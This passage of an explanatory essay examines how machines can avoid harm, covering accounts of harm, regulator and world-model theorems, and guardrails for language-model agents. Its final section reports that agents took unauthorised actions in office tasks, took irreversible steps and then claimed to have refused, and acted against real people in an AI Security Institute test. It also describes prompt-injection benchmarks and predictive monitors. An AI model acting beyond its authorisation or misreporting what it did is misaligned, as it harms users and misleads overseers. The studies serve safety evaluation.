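| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 0.0052 | – |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 | 0.0012 | 77% |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 | 0.0005 | 90% |

The percentages are large, but the absolute amounts are small. Moving from 19.3 to 17.3 mg gives up about 0.09 points of average improvement to avoid 0.004 points of expected harm, which is worthwhile only if harm counts far more than benefit. Richens and colleagues defend a large $\lambda$ because medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm. This drug gives less support to their conclusion that ignoring harm will often lead to "extreme harm values".

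The harm figures also depend on how one reads the model. They cover only symptoms, although a doctor worried about a high dose is probably thinking of side effects. In a meta-analysis, random variation in $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ usually describes differences between trials, but here it has to describe differences between patients. The calculation also gives each patient the same noise $\varepsilon$ at both doses, so the noise cancels out. No trial can check this assumption, because nobody can take both doses at once. If the noise at the two doses were independent, the expected harm would be larger.

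### Which alternative to compare

One well-known difficulty with the counterfactual account is that it can seem to count failing to benefit someone as harming them. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but she hasn't harmed him. Richens and colleagues reply that her action should be compared with a default, which here is not giving him the clubs. If Alice worked in a golf shop and Bob had already paid, the default would be handing them over, and keeping them would harm him. Likewise, a passer-by who doesn't treat a patient causes no harm by their measure, but a doctor whose guidelines require treatment A may cause harm by withholding it.

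This gives plausible answers, but the formula doesn't supply the default. Somebody has to decide what the agent owes the other person and set the default accordingly, much as the designers of Winfield's rescue robot decided how bad a fall was. If that robot's default were to stand still, failing to save someone would never count as harm.

Pre-emption is a different problem. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so by the simple comparison, Alice does him no harm. Richens and colleagues solve this by comparing Alice's theft with a situation in which she leaves the clubs alone and Eve still does nothing. They call this path-specific harm because it leaves out the effect Alice's action has through Eve.

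Richens and colleagues don't give a rule for when to use the path-specific measure of harm instead of the ordinary one. In one of their examples, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In another, Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob and might deny that she harmed the captive. Richens and colleagues use the path-specific measure for the theft and the ordinary one for the shooting, so their method depends on a prior judgement about which effects matter.

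*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a causal account instead. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an action harms someone if it causes them to end up below a default level of well-being, when an alternative could have led to something better. The test for causation allows some of the actual facts to be held fixed, so if we hold fixed the fact that Eve did not steal the clubs, we find that Alice's theft caused Bob's loss.

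Richens and colleagues object that this finds harm in too many places. They describe an officer who doesn't try to save a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

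Richens and colleagues make a similar objection to *Quantifying Harm* (2022), in which Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure the amount of harm. On their reading, this amount is the shortfall from the best available alternative, so A harms a patient who dies after taking it if B would have saved her. Given the hidden facts in the example, A and B then each harm 16 patients in 100, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them. This seems wrong for a doctor who can't tell which patients need B, but it is more reasonable for one who could tell and gave A anyway.

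### Whether trials can identify harm

The table at the start of the example lists how many patients would have recovered untreated and then died. No trial could produce those rows. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, point out that a doctor who treats a patient never learns what would have happened without treatment, even after seeing the outcome. If a fraction $p_0$ of patients recover untreated and $p_1$ recover with treatment, the fraction whom the treatment harms can be anything in the range

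$$\max\{0,\ p_0 - p_1\} \le \text{fraction harmed} \le \min\{p_0,\ 1 - p_1\}.$$

For both A and B, the range runs from 0 to 20 per cent. A larger trial would measure the recovery rates more precisely but wouldn't narrow this range. It shrinks to a single value only when one of the outcomes is certain. If nobody recovers untreated, for example, a treatment can't kill anyone who would have recovered. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when the causal model is unknown. This is cautious, but the limit is 20 per cent for both treatments, so it gives no reason to prefer A.

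Judea Pearl and Scott Mueller proposed narrowing the range by combining trials with records of what patients choose. In one of their examples, 49 per cent of men given a drug in a trial recover, as do 21 per cent of men not given it. Outside the trial, 70 per cent of men choose the drug. Men who choose it and recover make up 49 per cent of all men, and men who decline it and recover make up 21 per cent. If the men in the trial are like those outside it, the men who would choose the drug account for every recovery among the treated men in the trial. Men who would decline the drug therefore never recover if they take it, so it harms exactly 21 per cent of men and benefits 49 per cent.

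Dawid and Senn think acting on these figures could be unethical. A doctor who weighs harm three times as heavily as benefit would withhold the drug, because 3 × 21 is more than 49. Recoveries would then fall from 49 to 21 per cent. They also doubt that volunteers in a trial resemble patients outside it. In one large arthritis study, patients differed in important ways even between two parts with nearly identical protocols.

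Their analysis of the example suggests a better use for the same information. If the doctor asks each man whether he wants the drug and follows his answer, 70 per cent recover. Similarly, with an allergy test, doctors could give treatment B to the 80 patients without the allergy and treatment A to the other 20, of whom 16 would recover. This would raise recoveries from 80 to 96, and doctors would only need to choose the treatment with the higher recovery rate for each test result.

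When no such test exists, the disagreement is about values as well as statistics. A patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer A, since each treatment gives her an 80 per cent chance. Preferring A requires some other reason, such as a doctor's special duty not to kill. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends people who accept such a duty, arguing that preferences about what would have happened can be coherent and that statisticians shouldn't prescribe which preferences a decision-maker has. This answers the charge of irrationality, but trial data still leave the harm unknown.

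The doctor's duty also needn't lead to more deaths. The harm-averse objective avoids needlessly harmful choices for any $\lambda$ above zero, so a doctor could use harm only to break ties between treatments with equal recovery rates. Dawid and Senn's ethical objection doesn't apply to a doctor who does this. She would still need evidence beyond recovery rates, such as post-mortems that found allergic reactions in patients who died after taking B.

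### A definition based on averages

In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) offer a definition that doesn't require the missing data. A treatment causes *interventionist harm* if patients with the same relevant features would do worse on average with it than with the alternative. An ideal randomised trial can measure this. They argue that the definition also fits medical practice, in which a doctor meets the standard of due care by giving an accepted treatment, even if some patients would have done better without it.

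Neither A nor B is harmful on this definition, so it does not distinguish between them. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud reply to Mueller and Pearl that people who accept counterfactual definitions and those who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. That may be true of most treatments, but ties like the one between A and B remain.

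Sawant and Stensrud (2026), in *Counterfactual harm*, find another problem when there are more than two options. They rank the outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects) and invent three options:

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

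At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would end up prescribing weak antibiotics. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

The circle arises because this rule counts how many patients lose but ignores how much they lose. This problem doesn't affect Richens and colleagues' objective in the same way. With any $\lambda$ of zero or more, their system leaves the default only if expected benefit is at least as large as expected harm, so switching can't worsen the average outcome. In this example all three options average 3.5, so any positive $\lambda$ would keep the system at whichever option it started from.

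### What a system has to represent

The accounts of harm require different information:

| Account of harm | What the system must represent |
|---|---|
| Non-comparative | The likely outcomes of each action and a level that counts as badly off |
| Temporal | The likely outcomes of each action and the person's present state |
| Interventionist | The average outcome of each action for people with the same relevant features |
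| Counterfactual | How the same person would fare under the action and under a default |
| Causal | What would cause the outcome, which alternatives exist and a default level of well-being |

A world model that predicts outcomes accurately is enough for the first three accounts, if someone supplies the level or the list of features, but not for the other two. Winfield's engine could perfectly predict a patient's chance of recovery under A and under B without being able to identify which treatment kills people who would have lived. So if Wallach and Allen meant harm in the counterfactual sense, most machines with explicit consequence models can't meet their condition.

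None of the accounts requires the machine to work this out at run time. A dispensing machine could store the 17.3 mg dose, just as an industrial arm stores its speed limit. But if patients began to respond differently, whoever recalculated the dose would need to know more than how many got better.

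## What has been proved about internal models

Tests of particular machines can show that some prevent harm without a model of consequences, but only a proof can show that a whole class of machines needs one. The best-known attempt at such a proof is a theorem that the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. If the title were true in a strong sense, any machine that reliably kept people from harm would have to model whatever could hurt them.

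### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby measured regulation by entropy, which expresses how unpredictable the outcome is. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

If a thermostat turns the boiler on whenever the room is cold, the room always ends up warm, and the entropy of the outcome is zero. If it instead tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the boiler on, the room ends up warm half the time and cold half the time, and the entropy is one bit. A regulator that achieves the lowest entropy therefore generally has to respond to each state of the system in one fixed way.

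*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof establishes only this fixed rule, and only under several strong assumptions. Conant and Ashby call the rule a model because the regulator's actions correspond to the system's states, as "on" does to cold and "off" to warm. But the rule may assign the same action to every state. For example, a heater with no switch could keep a well-insulated cellar at 20°C by running constantly. It would count as a model of the cellar, even though nobody could learn anything about the cellar by watching it.

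The word "every" in the title is also too strong. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". A thermostat that picks at random between two identical boilers regulates the room well, but it follows no fixed rule, so only its simpler equivalent has to be a model. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since a bedroom temperature held at exactly 45°C has zero entropy.

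Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that control engineers have a more precise result, the *internal model principle*. For linear systems, if a controller must cancel a given class of disturbances perfectly, even when the system differs slightly from its specification, it has to contain a copy of whatever generates them. For example, to cancel the daily swing in outdoor temperature completely, a thermostat would need a component that oscillates with a 24-hour period. That component would represent the weather rather than the effects of the boiler. The principle doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat, which lets the temperature vary by a few degrees.

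Ruffini proposes a looser definition, in which a regulator contains a model of a system if knowing the regulator makes it possible to describe the system with a shorter program. He proves that the more a regulator simplifies the record of a system's behaviour, the more likely it is to share substantial information with the system. This makes a connection probable but not necessary, and the shared information need not concern injuries.

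### Machines with no apparent model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). According to Richens and colleagues, he proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from a continuous loop of sensing and acting. A thermostat, for example, doesn't have to predict when the room will be warm enough, because it can keep reading the thermometer.

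The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described simple vehicles that illustrate the same point. In one design, a light sensor on each side makes the wheel on that side turn faster in brighter light. A lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, so the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp. With heat sensors instead, it would veer away from people without predicting a collision. The e-puck's infrared obstacle avoidance is similarly simple, and it prevented collisions in the corridor experiment even with the consequence engine switched off.

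If a person stands directly ahead, however, both sensors give the same reading and the vehicle speeds up straight towards them. A designer who anticipated this case could fix it with another wire.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covers every good regulator, including machines like Braitenberg's. They begin with a *good set*, the combinations of machine state and surroundings that count as success. For a thermostat, it might contain every combination in which the room is between 19 and 25°C.

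Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the boiler is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat turns the boiler on if the room is at 20 or below, turns it off at 23 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the room is at 19 and the boiler is off, the next step takes the room to 18 before the thermostat can respond. So a combination of temperature and boiler state can be in the good set and still lead out of it.

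Virgo and colleagues therefore define a *regulating set*, a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. In this example, the room cycles through six combinations, which form a regulating set:

| Boiler | Room temperatures in the regulating set | Belief an observer can attribute |
|---|---|---|
| On | 20, 21, 22 | "The room is between 20 and 22" |
| Off | 21, 22, 23 | "The room is between 21 and 23" |

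The attributed beliefs must change as a reasonable person's would. If the room is between 20 and 22 with the boiler on, it will be between 21 and 23 after the next step. If the sensor then reads 23 or above, the temperature must be 23. The thermostat switches the boiler off, and the observer now attributes the belief "between 21 and 23", which includes 23. This belief is less precise than the evidence allows, but Virgo and colleagues permit forgetting as long as the belief never excludes a real possibility.

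If a machine has a regulating set, an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and according to which its goal is always met. The converse also holds. The proof is short because each condition on the regulating set translates directly into a condition on the beliefs.

However, the observer makes several choices. The largest regulating set in this example contains 12 of the 14 combinations in the good set, all except "off at 19" and "on at 25". An observer who used this set would attribute the beliefs "between 19 and 24" and "between 20 and 25" to the same thermostat. The observer also decides which temperatures are good and supplies the rule that the boiler warms the room. If the thermostat could regulate a fish tank equally well, someone could attribute a model of the tank to it instead.

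Such a model may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can attribute a belief to it, but the belief never changes, and the same is true of the heater in the cellar. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with every clue. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop, since it switches between only two beliefs. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that engineers must build a model before they can design a regulator.

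The theorem applies to harm if the good set contains every situation in which nobody gets hurt. An interlock that keeps a shredder in that set then has a "model" of the shredder. Wallach and Allen's claim is true of all such devices, but only in a sense of "model" so broad that the claim is nearly trivial. The theorem doesn't establish even an implicit model as defined earlier, because the observer supplies the information about consequences instead of recovering it from the machine's behaviour. It also covers only systems without chance, and it doesn't cover a machine that makes harm as rare as possible but can't always avoid it.

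### Competence at many goals

Richens, who also led the work on counterfactual harm, and colleagues prove a stronger result about a narrower class of machines, those that can pursue many different goals. An example is a heating controller that accepts any goal its owner can specify, such as "get the room warm, then let it cool, then warm it again". The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat, which has only one goal.

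Let $P$ be the probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state. For example, $P$ might be the probability that a cold room is warm ten minutes after the controller turns on an unreliable boiler. In this theorem, a *world model* is a set of estimates of $P$ for every combination of state, action and next state.

Two numbers describe how competent the agent is. The *goal depth* $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals it can handle in sequence. The *failure rate* $\delta$ is how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, it must satisfy

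$$\text{chance of success} \ge (1-\delta) \times \text{best possible chance}.$$

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must achieve it at least 48 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the state fully and makes no random choices, that there are finitely many states, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can reach any state from any other.

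### How choices reveal a probability

The proof works by giving the agent goals with two incompatible options. Suppose someone offers the controller these:

- Turn the boiler on first. Then, in 50 trials of heating a cold room, have the room warm up at most $k$ times.
- Leave the boiler off first. Then, in 50 such trials, have the room warm up more than $k$ times.

Either option is enough, but the first action commits the controller to one of them. In each trial it has to let the room get cold, turn the boiler on and see what happens. It can't influence the result, so the first option succeeds with probability

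$$\Pr(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k} \binom{50}{r} P^r (1-P)^{50-r},$$

where $X$ is the number of times the room warms up. Each trial involves two sub-goals, and the opening action is another, so the depth is $2 \times 50 + 1 = 101$.

Suppose $P$ is 0.3. For $k = 14$, the first option has a 45 per cent chance and the second 55 per cent, so a perfect controller leaves the boiler off. For $k = 15$, the chances are 57 and 43 per cent, and it turns the boiler on. Someone who didn't know $P$ could raise $k$ from zero, see the controller switch at 15, and estimate $P$ as 15/50, or 0.3. A controller with $\delta = 0.2$ might switch at 14, because the worse option is at least 80 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one. The estimate would then be 0.28.

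Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a complete world model. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.032 for agents with 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But they had built these agents with world models, so the experiment shows that a model can be recovered from an agent's choices, not that agents built without one acquire it.

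### Rare accidents

The permitted error becomes smaller as $P$ falls, but not nearly as fast as $P$ itself:

| Actual probability $P$ | Largest error at depth 101, $\delta = 0$ | Largest error at depth 101, $\delta = 0.5$ | Largest error at depth 10,001, $\delta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 0.0063 | 0.00045 |

For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the possible error at depth 101 is more than four times the probability. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the probability, the agent would have to handle sequences of about 200,000 sub-goals.

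This matters for harm because serious accidents are usually rare. Suppose the boiler has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flooding the cellar each time it starts. The chance of no flood in 50 starts is then 95 per cent, so when the two options concern floods, a perfect controller always chooses "at most $k$ floods", even when $k$ is zero. It would make the same choices if floods were impossible or happened in 1.3 per cent of starts. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with a limited depth or an imperfect success rate may not need to learn about some unlikely events.

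Other questions might reveal more. If the controller could also toss a fair coin, it could be asked either to flood the cellar at the first attempt or to toss ten heads in a row, which has a probability of about 0.00098. To do this well, it would need a fairly accurate estimate of the flood risk. But it would also have to be good at causing floods on request, which an owner who wants a dry cellar has no reason to train it to do.

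The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so in its current form it doesn't cover the worst harms, which can't be undone. It can cover a flooded cellar, because someone can pump the water out. But if the boiler burns the house down or kills somebody, the controller can't restore the earlier state or repeat the trial.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also consider agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. They prove that even if such an agent always makes the best choice, nobody can work out any of the probabilities from its policy.

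Suppose a controller only has to make the room warm by the next reading. It should turn the boiler on if that works 90 per cent of the time and leaving it off works 20 per cent of the time, and also if the figures are 30 and 10 per cent. We can infer from its choice that heating is at least as likely to work as not heating, but we can't infer either probability. To prove the general result, Richens and colleagues consider an environment where every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities.

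This result supports Wallach and Allen's critics, since a machine can choose the least harmful action just by ranking the actions correctly. A safety function that deals with immediate dangers could do that without containing a recoverable world model. But the action that does the least harm over the next ten minutes may not do the least harm overall. For example, a controller that turned the heating off whenever the boiler overheated might let the pipes freeze overnight.

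### Chance and incomplete information

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that make random choices, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. An agent that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, so it would satisfy a $\delta$ of one half, but its choices would reveal nothing.

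With $m$ trials, Cifuentes's limit on the error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For 50 trials and $\delta = 0$, this gives about 0.11 when $P$ is 0.5 and 0.034 when $P$ is 0.001. The second figure is about 34 times $P$, so the guarantee is even weaker for rare accidents.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for an agent that makes no random choices. The agent might choose between two goals, one that the event happens once and the other that it fails to happen $s$ times in a row. A perfect agent chooses the first only if $P$ is greater than $(1-P)^s$. If the risk of a flood is one in a thousand, it would choose the single flood only when $s$ exceeded about 6,900.

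His most surprising extension shows that the result also holds for agents that can't fully observe their surroundings, even a controller with a broken thermometer. If the controller acts at random for long enough, the room will eventually get cold and the boiler will come on, so it can complete the 50 trials without detecting any of them. Only its first decision requires information, because it depends on whether more than $k$ successes are likely.

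This works only because the goals concern the actual temperature and set no time limit. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned the controller's observations instead, it might not need to represent the real probabilities. A controller whose thermometer always reads 20°C could satisfy the goal "keep the reading at 20" in a freezing house. Likewise, a car that only has to avoid recording a collision needs no information about people its sensors miss. Designers who rely on the theorem therefore have to define success by what happens to people.

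### A criticism of uniform competence

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is equally competent at every goal. They prove that if an agent chooses each action from the current state alone, without randomness, and performs below the optimum, then for any $\delta$ below one it must fall short of the required success rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

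It is easy to see how small weaknesses can add up. If an agent has 95 per cent of the best possible chance at each of 100 independent steps, it has only

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$$

of the best possible chance of completing them all.

The criticism applies more to how Richens and colleagues state their theorem than to their proof. They note that the proof requires competence at only a small selection of about $n$ goals. But someone still has to show that a real agent is competent at those goals.

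Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time, so that an agent can count as reliable about some parts of its world and not others. They prove that for a transition that passes the check, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P).$$

With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0$, the limit is about 0.005 whatever $P$ is, again about five times a probability of one in a thousand. The method also needs the true probability as an input. An engineer who already had a figure for the flood risk could check whether the controller's choices were consistent with it, but couldn't use the method to discover a hazard that nobody had measured.

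Lu and colleagues argue that success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, and that errors elsewhere may not matter. That is reasonable for completing tasks, but an engineer trying to prevent harm would need to check different transitions, because the steps that endanger bystanders may have little effect on whether the machine completes its task.

### Information that a machine contains but doesn't use

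The theorem about many goals is the best mathematical support for Wallach and Allen's view. They were writing about multipurpose machines that respond flexibly, and the theorem shows that an agent that handles a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain information about the consequences of its actions. Software agents built on language models come closer to this description than a thermostat does.

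But the theorem establishes an implicit model, not an explicit model of consequences. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people use "world model" for very different things and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues make clear that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or any other purpose.

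The heating controller's policy could in principle be an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and every history. Someone who reads entries for many different goals can work out how likely the boiler is to overheat a room. But when the owner asks for a warm nursery by seven o'clock, the controller looks up only the entries for that goal. If the goal doesn't mention the baby's safety, the best way to achieve it may be to run the boiler at full power, and the information about overheating in the rest of the table does nothing to prevent this.

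The theorem therefore supports only the first part of Wallach and Allen's condition, that the machine has information about consequences. It also doesn't apply to machines that are merely safe. A heater that stayed off whatever goal it was given would never overheat anyone and would need no model of the room.

Even a perfect set of transition probabilities would also leave out the comparison that the counterfactual account of harm requires.

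Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a world model from a capable agent and checking the agent's plans against it. This would put the agent's hidden information in a separate monitor, which could be designed to look for harm. But engineers would still need other evidence about rare accidents, such as records of past floods and fires, because the extracted model could assign a probability of zero to a one-in-a-thousand accident.

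## Software agents and separate predictors that judge their actions

Checking a capable agent's plans against a separate model would be most useful for software agents. These are programs that use a language model, like the ones behind chatbots, to carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages or buying things. The same agent might rearrange a meeting and repair a website, so it is a good example of the multipurpose machines Wallach and Allen had in mind.

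### Why fixed limits are hard to write

An engineer can limit an industrial arm's speed because the speed is a single number. A software agent acts by writing text, and a command of 40 characters, drawn from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard, can take

$$95^{40} \approx 10^{79}$$

different forms. Most of them are nonsense, but far too many are valid for anyone to check them one by one, as Jeannin and colleagues checked the ACAS X table.

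The effect of a command also depends on the computer that runs it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to get a Python project to run. It changes the version of Python that the whole computer uses, and the project works. But other programs relied on the old version, and the owner may have to reinstall the entire system. A designer who knew about this danger could forbid the change, but would still have to think of every other command that solves one problem and causes a worse one later.

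Some stored limits work well. A bank can cap what an agent spends, as it caps cash withdrawals, and an administrator can withhold permission to delete files. A mail program can hold each message until the user approves it, which matters because nobody can unsend an email that the recipient has read. But these limits make the agent less useful, and a user who has to approve 200 messages a day will probably stop reading them.

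### Extra actions that nobody asked for

Researchers have tested agents for such harms since at least 2023. For example, ToolEmu (2023) emulates high-stakes tools so that risky behaviour harms no one (*ADMITBench*, 2026).

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a more recent test with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the user has authorised. If $W$ is the set of changes that the agent makes and $A$ is the authorised set, the unauthorised side effects are

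$$W \setminus A,$$

meaning everything in $W$ that isn't in $A$. A program compares the two sets, so no person or language model has to judge the result. The researchers ran 11 language models on every task, with no guardrail, and found side effects in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs.

| Type of task | Example | Unauthorised action | Runs with side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when there are two | Forwarding one without asking | 38.8% |
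| Overreach | Reply to a customer about an outage | Also commenting on an internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request for a document | Replying to an older or similar email | 7.8% |
| Cascade | Move a meeting to 11 o'clock | Sending new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

Ordinary measures of success miss many of these failures. Of the runs counted as successful, 12.8 per cent had side effects. That figure is somewhat misleading, because it includes every run of the ambiguous tasks, which have no goal to meet. Without those tasks it falls to 4.1 per cent, which is still a lot for an assistant that handles hundreds of requests a week.

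The test measures whether an agent stayed within its instructions, not whether it foresaw the results or hurt anyone. An agent might correctly predict that the partners will receive new invitations and assume that the user would want this. Even so, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed nearly the same share of tasks, while DeepSeek V3.2 caused side effects in 23.9 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent. So the ability to finish a task is a poor guide to how carefully an agent does it.

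Agents may also recognise a problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, adds that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

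### A guardrail that looks ahead

Chen and colleagues built a guardrail called SafePred, which uses a second language model as a world model. Before the agent acts, the guardrail goes through these steps:

1. It gives the world model the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's recent steps and a list of safety rules.
2. The world model predicts what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether anyone could undo it.
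3. It lists the rules that these predicted results would break, and a formula turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the guardrail explains the problem and the agent proposes something else.

In one case, an agent was about to type the placeholder "password" into a prompt for an administrator's password. The world model predicted that the password could end up in logs or scripts. After the warning, the agent waited for the user to type the password.

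Chen and colleagues tested the SafePred guardrail on two sets of tasks. OS-Harm covers desktop programs and includes attacks and the agent's own mistakes. WASP covers prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page for the agent to obey. They compared SafePred with an unguarded agent, an agent given the safety rules in its instructions, and HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that checks actions against similar rules without predicting their consequences.

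| | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Rules in the instructions | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred cut rule-breaking from 13 to 1 per cent of tasks on OS-Harm and from about 45 to 2 per cent on WASP. It also helped the agent finish more tasks, because its warnings included advice on what to do instead. But an average task took about three times as long and used 248,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), up from 133,000.

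Much of the improvement doesn't depend on prediction. On WASP, HarmonyGuard achieved an improvement of 38 percentage points without prediction, compared with SafePred's 43. This makes sense because a planted instruction is already on the screen when the agent obeys it.

Prediction should matter most for delayed harms like the broken Python installation. But Chen and colleagues classify only 44 OS-Harm tasks this way, and the unguarded agent already followed the rules in 41 of them. SafePred followed the rules in all 44, three more than the unguarded agent. Without its long-term forecast, SafePred complied about as often as the unguarded agent, which suggests that the forecast helped in those three tasks. An agent with a general safety warning in its instructions also complied in all 44 tasks but completed only one. Chen and colleagues report that SafePred completed 35 per cent of these tasks,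 but their other figures imply 11 tasks, or 25 per cent, compared with ten for the unguarded agent.

False alarms were uncommon. On recorded steps from WASP, SafePred flagged 4.5 per cent of the safe actions, while the best guardrail without prediction flagged 2.5 per cent. Over a long task this adds up. If an agent takes 20 safe actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

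$$1 - 0.955^{20} \approx 60\%.$$

Each one costs little if the agent simply tries again, but it could be expensive if the agent gives up.

### What happens when the predictions are wrong

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether such guardrails work because of their predictions. They used four models as agents and compared three arrangements: the agent had no external predictor, the agent could choose to consult one, or a guardrail checked the agent's actions and blocked those whose predicted results were dangerous.

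The optional predictor made little difference, and agents using two of the four models broke more rules than before. Agents consulted it in 25 to 47 per cent of digital tasks and hardly ever in the kind of household chores a robot might do. The compulsory check worked better on the digital tasks. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Agent's model | Safety, no predictor | Safety, compulsory check | Completion, no predictor | Completion, compulsory check |
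|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The check used about 6.3 times as many tokens. It worked less well on the household chores, where the share of tasks that agents completed with confirmed safety rose from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini but fell for the other three models.

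One reason is that the predictors often missed dangers more than one step ahead. Their overall accuracy could still be high, because most actions are safe. If five actions in a hundred are dangerous, a predictor that labels every action safe is right 95 per cent of the time but misses all five dangerous ones.

Zhao and colleagues then interfered with the predictions while keeping the rest of the guardrail. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks:

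| What the guardrail used | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text in place of the predictions | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results of trying the action in an isolated copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent broke fewer rules with irrelevant or reversed predictions than with normal ones. Judging by the completion scores, this was probably because it got less done and so had fewer opportunities to do damage. A better safety score therefore doesn't show that a guardrail predicted any harm. The normal predictions were valuable mainly because they let the agent do more of its work, and tracking people similarly helps factory arms keep working.

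The method in the last row tries an action in an isolated copy of the system. This should predict the action's immediate result more reliably than a language model can, yet the safety score was no better. The agent still broke rules later in the task, even though each action had passed its check.

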